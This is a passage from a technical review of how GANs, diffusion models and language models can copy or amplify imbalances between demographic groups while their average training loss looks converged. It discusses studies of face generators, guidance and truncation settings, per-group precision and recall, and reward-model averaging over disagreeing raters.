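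Blurred images may explain part of this difference. Jain (2020), in *A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, reports that at least three crowdworkers called each DCGAN face masculine and at least seven called each one white. Far fewer faces counted as feminine or non-white when a label required more than a simple majority. Either DCGAN rendered these groups less convincingly, or people who see an unclear face tend to assume it is a white man. Jain favours the first explanation because few workers chose the "can't tell" option. But workers who assumed a face was a white man would not have chosen that option either, so poor image quality could still have made women and non-white people seem rarer in the output than they were.

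Another experiment in the thesis avoids this problem by using coloured shapes. Each image shows two objects, each a cone, cylinder or sphere in red, green or blue, which gives 81 combinations. Jain trained DCGAN three times on a balanced set and three times on a skewed one, in which some combinations were almost nine times as common as others, and sorted 1,000 images from each run by hand. With balanced data, the model produced its most common combination almost eight times as often as its rarest. With skewed data, the mismatch between the generated images and the training set was considerably worse, and the missing combinations, 45 of the 81 in one run, were mostly those already rare in the data.

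Kenfack, Arapov and colleagues (2021), in *On the Fairness of Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, also found unequal output from balanced data. They inverted the colours of half the images in a set of handwritten digits and trained a Stacked GAN on the set ten times. A Stacked GAN generates an image through a series of smaller generators. Most runs favoured one colour, white in some runs and black in others. Since neither group was a minority, this looks like random drift during training. When one colour made up 70 per cent of the data, most runs favoured that colour. Five GANs trained on photographs of house numbers, with half the photographs darkened, also tended to favour one group.

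Because of this kind of drift, a single training run is poor evidence about a type of GAN. A group's share may be right on average over many runs but badly wrong in the deployed model.

Kenfack and colleagues also trained ProGAN on CelebA, which they report is 61.4 per cent women. They describe the generated faces as mostly female and light-skinned, with few dark-skinned faces, most of them of worse quality. They judged this by eye and give no counts, and CelebA itself has few dark-skinned people, so we can't tell whether ProGAN amplified the imbalance in its training data or only copied it.

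### Lighter skin in translated faces

A model that edits photographs is less able to drop a group, but it can change how the people in them look. Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN to turn CelebA's celebrities into engineering professors, using 16,500 photographs of each. In their examples, the model adds glasses and smiles, lightens the skin of non-white celebrities and makes women's faces more masculine. They had test sets of 100 celebrities each for white, non-white, male and female, but did not count how often any of these changes occurred. The thesis acknowledges this, and leaves open whether the model amplified a bias or only passed it on.

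Jain and colleagues attribute the changes to mode collapse. Cohen and colleagues' brain tumour experiment suggests a different explanation for the change of gender, which is that an adversarial loss favours translations that match the target photographs as a set. Women make up 61.4 per cent of CelebA by Kenfack and colleagues' count but at most about a fifth of the professors, so a perfect match would require turning most of the women into men. This explanation works less well for skin tone. Non-white people make up 28.6 per cent of CelebA by Khan and Mahmoud's count and about 24 per cent of the professors. Matching those shares would require little lightening, so if the examples are typical, the model lightened skin more than it needed to match the target photographs.

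An even smaller test looked at the female version of Snapchat's "My Twin" filter, which many practitioners believed was a GAN, although Snapchat had not confirmed this. The filter lightened the skin of five out of six women of colour by one shade. Of six white women, it lightened the skin of two, darkened the skin of two and left two unchanged. Jain and colleagues also mention the public criticism of PULSE for giving non-white people white features.

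### A GAN that copied its training shares

Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, ran the most careful of these experiments and found no amplification. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a later GAN that can learn from limited data, on three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection with race labels. In the three sets, 20, 50 and 80 per cent of the people were Black and the rest were white. They also tested a model trained on FFHQ, a standard training set for face generators that contains 70,000 photographs from Flickr. Crowdworkers labelled the perceived race of 1,000 images from each model.

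Among generated faces that the workers labelled Black or white, the Black share was 20.7 per cent for the first FairFace model, 51.3 per cent for the second and 78.4 per cent for the third. Each 95 per cent confidence interval included the share in the training data. For the first model, trained on 20 per cent Black faces, the interval runs from 17.6 to 23.8 per cent, which rules out a drop as large as those Jain and colleagues reported for DCGAN.

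| Model | Who assigned the labels | Group | Share of training photographs | Share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | Crowdworkers | Non-white | 24% | 1.3% |
| DCGAN | Crowdworkers | Feminine | 20% | 6.7% |
| DCGAN | Classifier | Female | 16.5% | 11.8% |
| ProGAN | Crowdworkers | Non-white | 24% | 11.3% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA (FairFace) | Crowdworkers | Black | 20% | 20.7% |
| StyleGAN2-ADA (FFHQ) | Crowdworkers | Black | 5.5% | 5.7% |

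The most obvious reason for the difference is the quality of the models. Even within the study by Jain and colleagues, the newer ProGAN preserved both groups better than DCGAN did. The FairFace models also trained for much longer. Each processed 25 million images, or about 2,000 passes through its data, whereas 50 passes through the professors' photographs come to fewer than 900,000 images. Some of the amplification in the earlier study could therefore be due to undertrained GANs.

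The results also depend on how unclear faces were counted. Maluleke and colleagues left out faces whose race the workers could not determine. Those faces made up about 15 per cent of 3,000 images from the FairFace models, and 41 per cent of the quarter with the lowest perceived quality. If one group's faces were more often too distorted to classify, the published shares would not show it. In the study of professors, an unclear face probably counted as white and male. These choices shift the two results in opposite directions, so the true difference between the models may be smaller than the table suggests. Nobody has varied the model, the training time and the labelling separately, so we can't say how much each contributes.

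### Truncation

Maluleke and colleagues did find amplification when they changed a setting that has nothing to do with training. StyleGAN converts its random input into an intermediate code $w$, from which it draws the face. *Truncation* moves this code towards the average code $\bar{w}$ before the face is drawn:

$$w' = \bar{w} + \gamma\,(w - \bar{w})$$

At $\gamma = 1$ the code is unchanged, and at $\gamma = 0$ every face is the same average face. Users often choose a value in between because unusual codes tend to give poor images. In the experiment, raters preferred images with $\gamma = 0.5$ to untruncated ones in 58.7 per cent of comparisons.

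For the FFHQ model, this setting reduced the share of Black faces from 4 per cent to zero. A simple calculation shows why a small group can vanish so quickly. Suppose that a single number drawn from a bell curve determines a face's group, and that the group is the top 4 per cent, which begins 1.75 standard deviations above the average. After truncation with $\gamma = 0.75$, only codes that started at least 2.33 standard deviations above the average still reach that point, and these are 1 per cent of the total. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the threshold rises to 3.5 standard deviations and the group's share falls to about 0.02 per cent. The real codes have many dimensions, but the same reasoning applies to any group that lies well away from the average.

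The effect of truncation depends on which group is the majority in the training data, not on race as such. Maluleke and colleagues trained a classifier, which was 84 per cent accurate, to label images generated at eleven levels of truncation. When 80 per cent of the training faces were Black, more truncation made the output more uniformly Black.

Users apply truncation after training, and it does not change the model's parameters. The same trained model can produce Black faces at their share of the training data or almost never, depending on the truncation level the user chooses. No training loss, even one calculated separately for each group, could reflect this difference.

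### Does quality differ between groups?

To compare quality, Maluleke and colleagues showed raters two generated faces and asked which was more likely to be fake. Overall, raters slightly preferred faces from models trained on more white faces. They preferred the model with 80 per cent white training data to the one with 20 per cent in 53.9 per cent of comparisons.

That does not necessarily mean that it was a better model. In a separate test with real photographs from FairFace, raters also preferred white faces to Black ones, in 55.2 per cent of comparisons. Maluleke and colleagues could not say whether this came from the raters or from better photographs of white people. If the same preference applied to the generated faces and the models were equally good, the model that produces more white faces would win

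$$0.5 + (0.8 \times 0.8 - 0.2 \times 0.2) \times 0.052 \approx 53.1\%$$

of the time, which is within the margin of error of the observed result. The overall FIDs of the three models were also nearly the same, at 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68.

Comparisons within each model are more revealing because they hold the generator fixed. Maluleke and colleagues' counts of the comparisons between a white and a Black face give these results:

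| Source of the two faces | White face preferred |
|---|---|
| Real photographs | 55.2% |
| Model trained on 80% Black faces | 54.7% |
| Model trained on 50% Black faces | 59.5% |
| Model trained on 20% Black faces | 60.4% |

When Black people were the large majority of the training data, raters preferred white faces about as much in generated images as in real photographs. When the shares were equal or Black people were in the minority, the preference was 4 or 5 points stronger. Sampling error would not usually produce a difference this large if the judgements were independent, but three workers answered each question, so the effective sample may be smaller. The difference suggests that the models rendered Black faces somewhat less convincingly even at equal shares, which they reproduced correctly. The preference for white faces in real photographs was also larger than the 53 per cent that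 Khan and Mahmoud found for women, so the raters' taste or the original photographs could entirely explain Khan and Mahmoud's result.

Maluleke and colleagues also ranked 3,000 generated faces by quality and report that the best images of each race tended to come from models trained on more people of that race. This evidence is thin. Of the 25 best white faces, none came from the model with 20 per cent white training data, 7 came from the balanced model and 18 came from the model with 80 per cent. Counts proportional to the training shares would have been about 3, 8 and 13. Among the best 500 white faces, the difference almost disappeared.

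Tests that don't rely on raters' tastes found similar results for other groups. In *Inclusive GAN*, Yu (2020) measured how well StyleGAN2 covered small groups in CelebA. Compared with validation photographs, its recall was 59 per cent for people with eyeglasses (6 per cent of the data) and 42 per cent for bald people (2 per cent). Precision was 70 per cent for people with eyeglasses and 75 per cent for bald people, so the generated bald people looked at least as realistic but showed less of their group's variety. Bald people might also be harder to cover for reasons unrelated to their number.

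Experiments that vary the size of a group can rule out that explanation. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) built three datasets for *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, each with a large and a small group: points near and far from the centre of a bell curve, digits mixed with pictures of clothing, and red digits mixed with green ones. In all three, recall was lower for the small group, and the gap widened as that group got smaller. The data are simple, but the researchers controlled the group's share, so the widening gap is good evidence that scarcity itself reduces coverage.

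### A discriminator whose scores differ by race

The adversarial loss averages the discriminator's scores over all faces. In *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024) looked at the individual scores instead. They used the published StyleGAN3 discriminator, which NVIDIA had trained on FFHQ, to score the real photographs in that collection. Raters then labelled the people in the 100 highest-scoring and 100 lowest-scoring photographs. In the top 100, 74 per cent of the faces were white and none were Black. Black faces were the largest group in the bottom 100.

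Lighting explains part of this, since scores rose steadily with image brightness. To test race more directly, Grissom and colleagues collected 1,043 photographs of Asian, Black and white men and women through an image search. White men with short hair scored highest. Long hair lowered the scores of men in every group, and Black men with long hair scored lowest. Differences among women were small, except that Black women with long hair scored lower. In a regression on the raters' descriptions, dark skin and long hair had the most negative effects.

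Grissom and colleagues reason that a biased discriminator will produce a biased generator. This is plausible, but they tested only one trained discriminator and none of its generator's images. Earlier work they cite also gives a reason for doubt, since it found that StyleGAN generates white women most often, while the discriminator they tested gave its highest scores to white men with short hair.

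Low scores for a group's real photographs are also not what one would expect if the generator were leaving that group out. For an ideal discriminator with a logarithmic loss,

$$\log\frac{D(x)}{1 - D(x)} = \log\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{model}}(x)}$$

so real examples of a missing group should have especially *high* scores. Lee and colleagues saw this pattern in a GAN trained on 25 clusters of points. They averaged the quantity on the left over 50 recorded steps for each training point, and it was higher in clusters that the generator produced rarely or not at all.

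The StyleGAN3 result could instead mean that the discriminator is less certain about Black faces. Jain's thesis proposes how that would harm a minority. A discriminator that has seen few examples of a group would be worse at telling real images of that group from fakes, and would score the fakes too high. The generator would then receive weaker gradients for these images and would improve them less. Lower scores for real Black faces are consistent with the discriminator being worse at recognizing real images of the group, but testing the rest of the hypothesis would require its scores for generated faces of each group.

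### Older faces from a balanced StarGAN

Deviyani tested StarGAN indirectly, by measuring whether its images improved a classifier. Deviyani trained StarGAN on 2,000 images from each of eight classes of gender, age and ethnicity. UTKFace supplied only 1,280 training photographs of people aged 65 or over, so rotated, enlarged and mirrored copies made up the shortfall. StarGAN then generated enough new faces to bring every class up to the size of the largest. A classifier trained on the original photographs recognised 60.4 per cent of older people and 98.1 per cent of younger ones. With StarGAN's images added to the training data, those figures were 80.1 and 97.5 per cent.

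The improvement is large, but a gap of 17 points remained even though both StarGAN and the classifier had trained on equal numbers. Adding rotated, enlarged and mirrored photographs of older people raised their accuracy more than StarGAN's images did, to 93.6 per cent, although accuracy for younger people fell to 89.0 per cent. On a second collection of faces, accuracy for older people was 57.7 per cent with StarGAN's images and 75.3 per cent with the altered photographs.

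One explanation is that StarGAN's ageing edits lacked something that real older faces have. The altered photographs contain only real wrinkles and grey hair, whereas StarGAN added these to younger people after training on 1,280 originals. But for ethnicity, StarGAN's images raised accuracy for all four groups and did slightly better overall than the altered photographs. The largest gain was for Asian people, from 75.2 to 89.2 per cent. A classifier's accuracy depends on much besides image quality, so these results don't show how well StarGAN rendered any group.

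### Loss curves and group results

None of these face studies shows a GAN's loss curves beside its results by group. Khan and Mahmoud report the number of training passes, the learning rate and the raters' votes, but no losses. Jain and colleagues, Kenfack and colleagues, and Maluleke and colleagues also show no losses. Grissom and colleagues used a model that was already trained. Deviyani gives the formulas for StarGAN's three losses, but monitored training by looking at sample images every 1,000 steps.

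The claim that a GAN's losses converged while it remained biased is therefore partly an inference. The inference is fairly safe for StyleGAN2-ADA, because 25 million images is a long training run and an overall FID below 6 indicates that it succeeded. It is much less safe for DCGAN after 50 passes. If DCGAN's only fault had been to reduce non-white faces from 24 to 1.33 per cent of its output, an ideal discriminator's loss would have been 1.25 instead of 1.39, a larger drop than for any of the missing groups considered earlier. The real discriminator was not ideal and the model had other faults, so its curve might have looked normal, but nobody can check.

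The closest direct evidence comes from simpler data. Fuge's two GANs, trained on a ring of clusters, ended with almost the same losses but very different diversity scores. Lee and colleagues plotted the discriminator's output for each of their 25 clusters during training, alongside the generated samples, instead of the overall loss. For pictures of people, the best example is the variational autoencoder for skin diseases, whose loss had converged while its error remained higher for dark skin. That model has no discriminator, so it supports the general argument but doesn't show how a GAN's loss curves behave.

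More recent tests of image generators have not closed this gap. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) examined faces from eight text-to-image models, none of them GANs. Four models produced mostly men, and two produced more than 80 per cent women. In six of the eight, people aged 20 to 39 made up over 80 per cent of the faces. It compared the faces with the world's population, not the models' training data, so it shows which groups are underrepresented in the output but not whether training copied or amplified the imbalance.

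A direct test would not be difficult. Researchers could train StarGAN or StyleGAN2 several times on a face collection with known group shares, save the model at regular intervals, and plot each group's share and quality alongside the losses. They would need several runs because the favoured group can change from one run to the next, as it did in Kenfack and colleagues' experiments with digits. Labelling would take the most work, though a classifier like the one Maluleke and colleagues used for truncation could do most of it once people had checked its errors for each group.

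## Do diffusion and language models have the same problem?

Diffusion and language models have no discriminator. Each minimizes a single loss with a fixed target, so its curve lacks the ambiguity of a GAN's. Two models evaluated on the same held-out data also have the same unknown loss floor, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their excesses over that floor.

But the loss is still an average over groups, and a 2 per cent group still has only 2 per cent of the weight.

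### The denoising loss

A diffusion model's network $D_\theta$ predicts a photograph $x_0$ from a copy with random noise $\varepsilon$ added at strength $\sigma$. The loss at that noise level is

$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_\theta(x_0 + \sigma\varepsilon,\, \sigma) - x_0 \rVert^2$$

and the total loss is a weighted average over noise levels.

If $m$ is the ideal prediction, the average of all the clean images that fit the noisy one, the loss splits exactly into two parts:

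$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x_0 - m \rVert^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_\theta - m \rVert^2$$

The first part is the floor and the second is the excess loss.

Getting a group's share wrong adds very little to this excess. Under heavy noise, the ideal prediction is close to the average of the whole dataset. Suppose a group makes up 2 per cent of the data and its average image is a distance $d$ from the average of the rest. A model that gives the group a share of only 0.2 per cent then predicts an image that is off by $0.018d$, which adds about $0.0003d^2$ to the loss. The difference between the group and the rest adds $0.02 \times 0.98\,d^2 = 0.0196d^2$ to the floor, which is about 60 times as much. Other variation among faces raises the floor further.

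The error raises the loss more at intermediate noise levels. With one weighting of the levels, the excess losses add up to the KL divergence between the data and the model, so the total is 0.028 nats, the same as for any other likelihood model. Most diffusion models use other weightings, chosen for image quality.

Splitting the denoising loss by group also produces a gap that even a perfect model would have. Under heavy noise, the ideal prediction lies $0.98d$ from the small group's average and $0.02d$ from the majority's, so if the two groups are equally varied, the small group's loss is about $0.96d^2$ higher. A model could remove this gap only by predicting the small group's faces more often than they occur.

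### Estimating the floor

For a finite dataset, the ideal prediction is a weighted average of its images, and the weight of each image $x_0$ is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t - x_0\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $x_t$ is the noisy image. Xu and colleagues used this to calculate the floor without training any model. The full calculation compares every noisy image with every clean one, which takes too long for a large dataset, so they worked with random subsets.

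At low noise, nearly all the weight belongs to the image that the noisy one came from. A random subset usually leaves that image out, which makes the estimate erratic. Always including it makes the estimated floor too low, because the image then appears in the subset more often than it would by chance. The final estimator includes it with a reduced weight, and on two small datasets it came very close to the full calculation.

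On all the image collections they examined, the floor began to rise steeply at a critical noise level that varied by dataset. Most of the existing models they compared had their largest excess losses at intermediate noise levels.

The floor is specific to the training set, so a model that reached it would have overfitted to the training images. Xu and colleagues therefore offer it as a reference for interpreting a loss, including the loss on a test set, rather than as a target. They report no results by group, but their method gives a value for each noisy image, so one could average those values over any labelled group.

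### Does a lower denoising loss mean better images?

Subtracting the floor makes the aggregate loss follow a more regular trend as computation increases. Xu and colleagues trained models with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters and plotted the lowest loss reached for each amount of computation on logarithmic scales. At one high noise level, subtracting the floor brought the points closer to a straight line, raising the correlation from 0.82 to 0.94. For the total loss minus its floor, the correlation was 0.99. A developer could use such a line to predict the loss of a larger model.

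The link between excess loss and image quality depends on the noise level. Xu and colleagues compared several ways of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and measured image quality by FID. Near the critical noise level, the models with larger excess loss had better FID. A smaller excess went with better FID only at lower noise levels. The comparison at these levels covers only four models, but the researchers then designed a training schedule that favours the lower levels, and FID improved. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, a larger collection, it improved from 2.29 to 2.08.

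So the total loss depends partly on noise levels where a lower loss did not improve the images. Two models could have the same total loss and produce images of different quality, even before anyone breaks down the results by group.

### Training on rare classes

Diffusion models produce worse images of rare classes. In *CORAL*, Rodriguez, Stromberg and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on a version of CIFAR-10 in which aeroplanes were 100 times as common as trucks, with the other classes in between. They then examined how the network's narrowest layer represented real images. The classes were moderately separate when the network had been trained on balanced data, but with the unbalanced version the rare classes overlapped substantially with the common ones. Rodriguez and colleagues link this overlap to "feature borrowing", in which generated images of a rare class show features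 of a common one.

*CORAL* argues that the imbalance itself contributes to the problem, in addition to the small number of examples, whereas *Contrastive Conditional-Unconditional Alignment for Long-tailed Diffusion Model* (2025) attributes the poor images to scarcity of data. If scarcity were the whole cause, adding more aeroplanes to the training set would not make the truck images worse. Part of the evidence in *CORAL* is a two-dimensional map of the internal representations, and such maps can distort distances, so the overlap is easier to establish than its cause.

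CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so the unbalanced version has about 50 trucks among some 12,400 images, or 0.4 per cent. If the model's excess loss on trucks were ten times its excess loss on the other images, its average excess loss would be less than 4 per cent higher than if the two were equal.

### Guidance changes the groups after training

Most diffusion models that respond to a request use *guidance*, which strengthens the effect of the request while the model removes noise. For an image $x$ and a request $y$, guidance aims at the distribution

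$$p_w(x \mid y) \propto p(x)\, p(y \mid x)^w$$

where the user chooses the scale $w$. At $w = 1$ there is no extra guidance. Higher values favour images that match the request unusually well, at the cost of variety. In *classifier guidance*, a separate classifier supplies $p(y \mid x)$. *Classifier-free guidance* derives it from the difference between the model's predictions with and without the request.

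The exponent can change group shares sharply. Let $u$ be the odds of a woman when there is no request, and $c$ the odds when the request is "a doctor" and $w = 1$. If all images within a group match the request equally well, the odds at scale $w$ are

$$u\left(\frac{c}{u}\right)^w$$

Suppose that women make up half of the people a model generates without a prompt and a third of those it generates with one. At a guidance scale of 4, their share falls to 6 per cent. The same formula can turn a majority into a minority. If women make up 63 per cent without a prompt and 55 per cent with one, a scale of 4 reduces their share to 31 per cent. Guidance reduces a group's share further whenever the prompt lowers it, even if the group is still in the majority with the prompt alone.

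Real shifts are smaller, because images within a group vary in how well they match the prompt. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) generated faces for 33 occupations at five guidance scales. With FLUX.2, a recent text-to-image model whose default scale is 4, the share of women in an occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points on average between scales of 1 and 5.

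They also found the asymmetry that the formula predicts. In occupations where most US workers are men, guidance increased FLUX.2's share of men for 96.2 per cent of the combinations of occupation and prompt wording. In occupations where most workers are women, it increased the share of women for only 39.6 per cent. Guidance switched from reducing women's share to increasing it at 63 per cent, not 50. Kim and colleagues attribute this to a surplus of women in the model's output when it is given no prompt. When they adjusted that output towards men, the switch moved to 50 per cent.

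Their CelebA results look even more dramatic but need more careful interpretation. With classifier guidance, the share of women varied across guidance scales by 39.2 percentage points for blond hair and 20.6 for smiling. These ranges start at a guidance scale of zero, where the request has no effect. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so part of the change for blond hair is the correct response to the request.

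A correction at one guidance scale does not necessarily work at another. Kim and colleagues tested an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, after it was fine-tuned to balance men and women at a scale of 7.5. Across scales from 2.5 to 12.5, women's share still varied by 19.3 points on average. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that checking every setting takes a lot of computation, because each combination of prompt, scale and random seed requires a complete generation run.

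The *sampler*, the procedure that removes the noise, is another such setting. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained models fixed and varied the sampler. Depending on the sampler's settings, the same model could reduce or amplify the bias in its training data. They hypothesized that fresh random noise during generation leads to rarer kinds of image.

Like truncation in StyleGAN, these settings do not change the trained parameters, so a model with a single training loss can produce many different group shares. Prompts can also differ from the training data. Roos and colleagues describe a study by Seshadri and colleagues in which Stable Diffusion seemed to amplify gender stereotypes. Much of the effect disappeared after accounting for the difference between the detailed training captions and the short, gender-neutral test prompts. A loss on held-out captions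 would not measure how the model responds to short prompts.

### Men's and women's faces

Vérine and colleagues reported losses alongside group results for diffusion models, which none of the GAN studies of faces did. They used two published versions of the EDM model, VP and VE, which differ in how they add noise. Both had been trained on FFHQ, whose faces are 56 per cent women by the researchers' count. A classifier labelled the generated faces as male or female, and the researchers discarded images until the shares matched either the data or an even split. They also fine-tuned *conditional* versions, which take the person's sex as an input, so the shares can be set directly.

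They then estimated precision and recall separately for each sex, using 20,000 generated images and as many real ones. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Shares | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VP, original | As in data | 95.2 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 87.5 |
| VP, original | Equal | 95.6 | 97.8 | 91.7 | 87.2 |
| VP, conditional | As in data | 96.8 | 98.4 | 91.5 | 84.7 |
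| VP, conditional | Equal | 96.4 | 98.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| VE, original | As in data | 95.9 | 98.0 | 87.8 | 83.4 |
| VE, original | Equal | 97.2 | 97.6 | 85.8 | 83.6 |
| VE, conditional | As in data | 98.2 | 97.4 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| VE, conditional | Equal | 95.5 | 98.7 | 90.9 | 81.2 |

Recall was lower for women in every row, so the generated images covered less of the variety among real women than among real men. Women are the majority in FFHQ, so a shortage of photographs can't be the reason. Their photographs may be more varied and therefore harder to cover.

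The table also gives an idea of the measurement error. Changing the proportions of men and women should not affect how well the same model renders each sex, so the two rows for each model should agree. They nearly do for VP, but for the conditional VE model the recall gap is 2.7 points in one row and 9.7 in the other. A single difference of a few points is therefore weak evidence, although the direction of the recall gap is consistent.

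The most useful result is that the models covered men and women unequally even when the denoising losses for the two groups were nearly equal. The original VP model had a persistent gap between these losses. Conditional training almost eliminated it, but the recall gap grew from 4.2 to 6.8 points with the data's shares of men and women, and from 4.5 to 7.7 with equal shares. In the original VE model, the losses were already fairly balanced, yet recall still differed by 4.4 or 2.2 points.

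### What cross-entropy averages over

A language model divides text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Cross-entropy gives every token the same weight, so a dialect's influence on the average loss depends on how many of its tokens are in the data.

The best case for trusting this average is strong. By a standard result, Pinsker's inequality, a small excess loss limits how wrong the model's probabilities can be. If $\delta$ is the largest error in the probability of any set of next tokens, averaged over contexts, then

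$$\delta \le \sqrt{\frac{\text{excess loss}}{2}}$$

With an excess of 0.02 nats per token, $\delta$ is at most 0.10. Any ability that depends on predicting such text well must therefore be fairly good on average. Loss also falls predictably as models grow. Xu and colleagues note that the resulting scaling laws, which help predict the performance of larger models, have received much of the credit for the success of language models.

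The same guarantee is weak for a small group. A dialect that supplies 2 per cent of the tokens could have an excess loss of 1 nat while everyone else's is zero, and the limit on $\delta$ for that dialect would be 0.71. Bi and colleagues make the general point that a model can do well on average and still perform poorly on specialised tasks, for unusual users and in languages with little data.

Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *Paloma*, a test that measures a language model's loss separately on 546 domains of English and computer code. Models trained only on Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages, had unusually high losses on many of these domains. The researchers also found that the most frequent strings in the vocabulary dominate the average loss.

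Comparisons between languages or dialects need a common unit. Suppose a sentence and its translation each have a total loss of 60 nats, but the tokeniser splits one into 20 tokens and the other into 40. The losses per token are 3.0 and 1.5, although the model predicts both sentences equally well. Comparing the total loss on the same translated sentences avoids this problem. The lowest achievable loss may still differ, since one dialect's spelling may be less predictable than another's.

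As with guidance, users can also change a language model's output without changing its loss. The *temperature* setting $T$ raises each probability to the power $1/T$ before the model picks a token. If the next word is "he" with probability 90 per cent and "she" with probability 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 reduces "she" to 1.2 per cent. Always choosing the most probable word removes "she" completely. The training loss stays the same because it is calculated from the original probabilities.

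### Biographies of men and women

Vérine and colleagues also had four language models write short biographies in the style of Wikipedia. Two were versions of Meta's Llama 3.2, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and two were versions of Google's 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. About a quarter of the real biographies in their collection describe women. They assigned each text to a sex by counting pronouns, converted the texts to numbers with a separate model, and estimated precision and recall as they had for the faces. These are the percentages before any fine-tuning:

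| Model | Precision, men | Precision, women | Recall, men | Recall, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 55.7 | 76.9 | 77.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 53.1 | 78.4 | 87.4 | 72.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, pretrained | 66.2 | 87.1 | 97.0 | 84.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruction-tuned | 62.6 | 84.9 | 96.8 | 90.3 |

The gaps are much larger than for faces, up to 25 points in precision and 15 in recall. The generated biographies of women more often resembled real ones but covered less of the range found in real biographies. A model that kept writing the same few plausible life stories for women would produce this pattern.

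The larger Llama model had a higher overall recall than the smaller one, at 91.4 per cent against 86.1. Recall rose for both sexes but rose more for men, so the gap between them widened from 11.5 to 15.1 points. An average would show the improvement but not the wider gap.

According to the main text, group shares matched the data for both biographies and faces, but the appendix describes filtering samples only for faces and reports that as few as 16 per cent of the unmodified models' biographies were about women. This does not undermine the comparison, because precision and recall were calculated within each sex. Gaps of 19 to 24 points in precision and 8 to 12 in recall remained when the prompt specified a man or a woman, which fixes the shares directly.

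### Changes hidden in a smooth curve

The groups in an average need not be groups of people. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for groups of tokens that a model learns to predict at about the same time. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss curve both by token and by direction of movement in the space of the model's parameters. It has three steps:

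1. At intervals during training, find the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, each at right angles to those already found. Discard any direction along which the average loss does not fall over the whole of training.
2. For each token, estimate how much of the change in its loss comes from movement along each direction.
3. Group the tokens whose resulting curves have a similar shape.

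The second step uses a standard approximation. If $b$ is a direction of length 1 and training moves the parameters by $\Delta\theta$, the part of the change in token $x$'s loss that belongs to $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b, \nabla L(x;\theta)\rangle\,\langle b, \Delta\theta\rangle$$

plus a correction for curvature. The first factor is the slope of the token's loss in that direction, and the second is how far training moved along it. A token's loss can fall along one direction while it rises along another, which leaves its ordinary curve smooth.

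Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves separated the digits by position, but not by whether they required carrying a 1. At most 51 per cent of the tokens in any group involved a carry, compared with 97 per cent in the best group found with POLCA. The average loss had levelled off after about 1,000 steps, yet 35.5 per cent of POLCA's groups had their sharpest change after that point, compared with none of the groups based on ordinary curves.

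They then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia. One group contained the words "to" and "from" when they came after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the model improved on one kind of noun phrase as it got worse on another.

A change in POLCA's curves may not reflect a change in what the model can do, because movement along other directions may offset it. For each direction, the researchers removed tokens whose loss had risen overall along it, which discarded many of the examples that someone looking for failing groups would want to keep. POLCA also needs frequent saved copies of the model, which makes it resource-intensive at larger scales.

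### Errors that come and go

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, show a clearer change in behaviour, although they measured accuracy instead of loss. They tested whether language models choose the right verb form in phrases like "the athletes near the bike know", where the singular noun "bike" next to the verb can lead a model to prefer "knows". The models came from the PolyPythia series and had 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten versions with different random starting points.

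For the verb "to be", the models at first almost always preferred "is", the more common form. They were right on nearly every singular subject and wrong on nearly every plural one, so their average accuracy was about half. Between roughly 128 and 512 training steps, accuracy rose sharply for plural subjects, except those followed by a singular noun, and fell sharply for singular subjects followed by a plural noun. The models had apparently begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. Average accuracy improved little until somewhere between 256 and 512 steps, and then rose.

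Performance later improved on every sentence type, so the failure was temporary and came early in training rather than persisting after convergence. It still shows that a flat average can hide large changes in opposite directions. Michaelov and Arnett could see these changes because they had designed the sentence types in advance. Few collections of ordinary text are labeled this way.

### When raters disagree

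Language models usually receive further training on human preferences, and here even a perfect average can leave a minority badly served. Raters compare pairs of answers, and a *reward model* learns to give each answer a score $r$. It predicts that a rater will prefer A to B with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose that 80 per cent of raters always prefer A and the other 20 per cent always prefer B. The average loss is

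$$-0.8\ln p - 0.2\ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.8$. There it equals 0.50, made up of a loss of 0.22 for the majority and 1.61 for the minority. A coin toss would have a loss of 0.69 for both, so the best possible model is much worse than chance at predicting the minority's choices. Its excess loss is zero. More data from the same mixture of raters and longer training would change nothing.

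The same data could come from a population without any groups, in which each rater chooses A 80 per cent of the time. The average loss would again be 0.50, but it would be the same for every rater. With one anonymous choice per rater, no calculation can distinguish the two populations.

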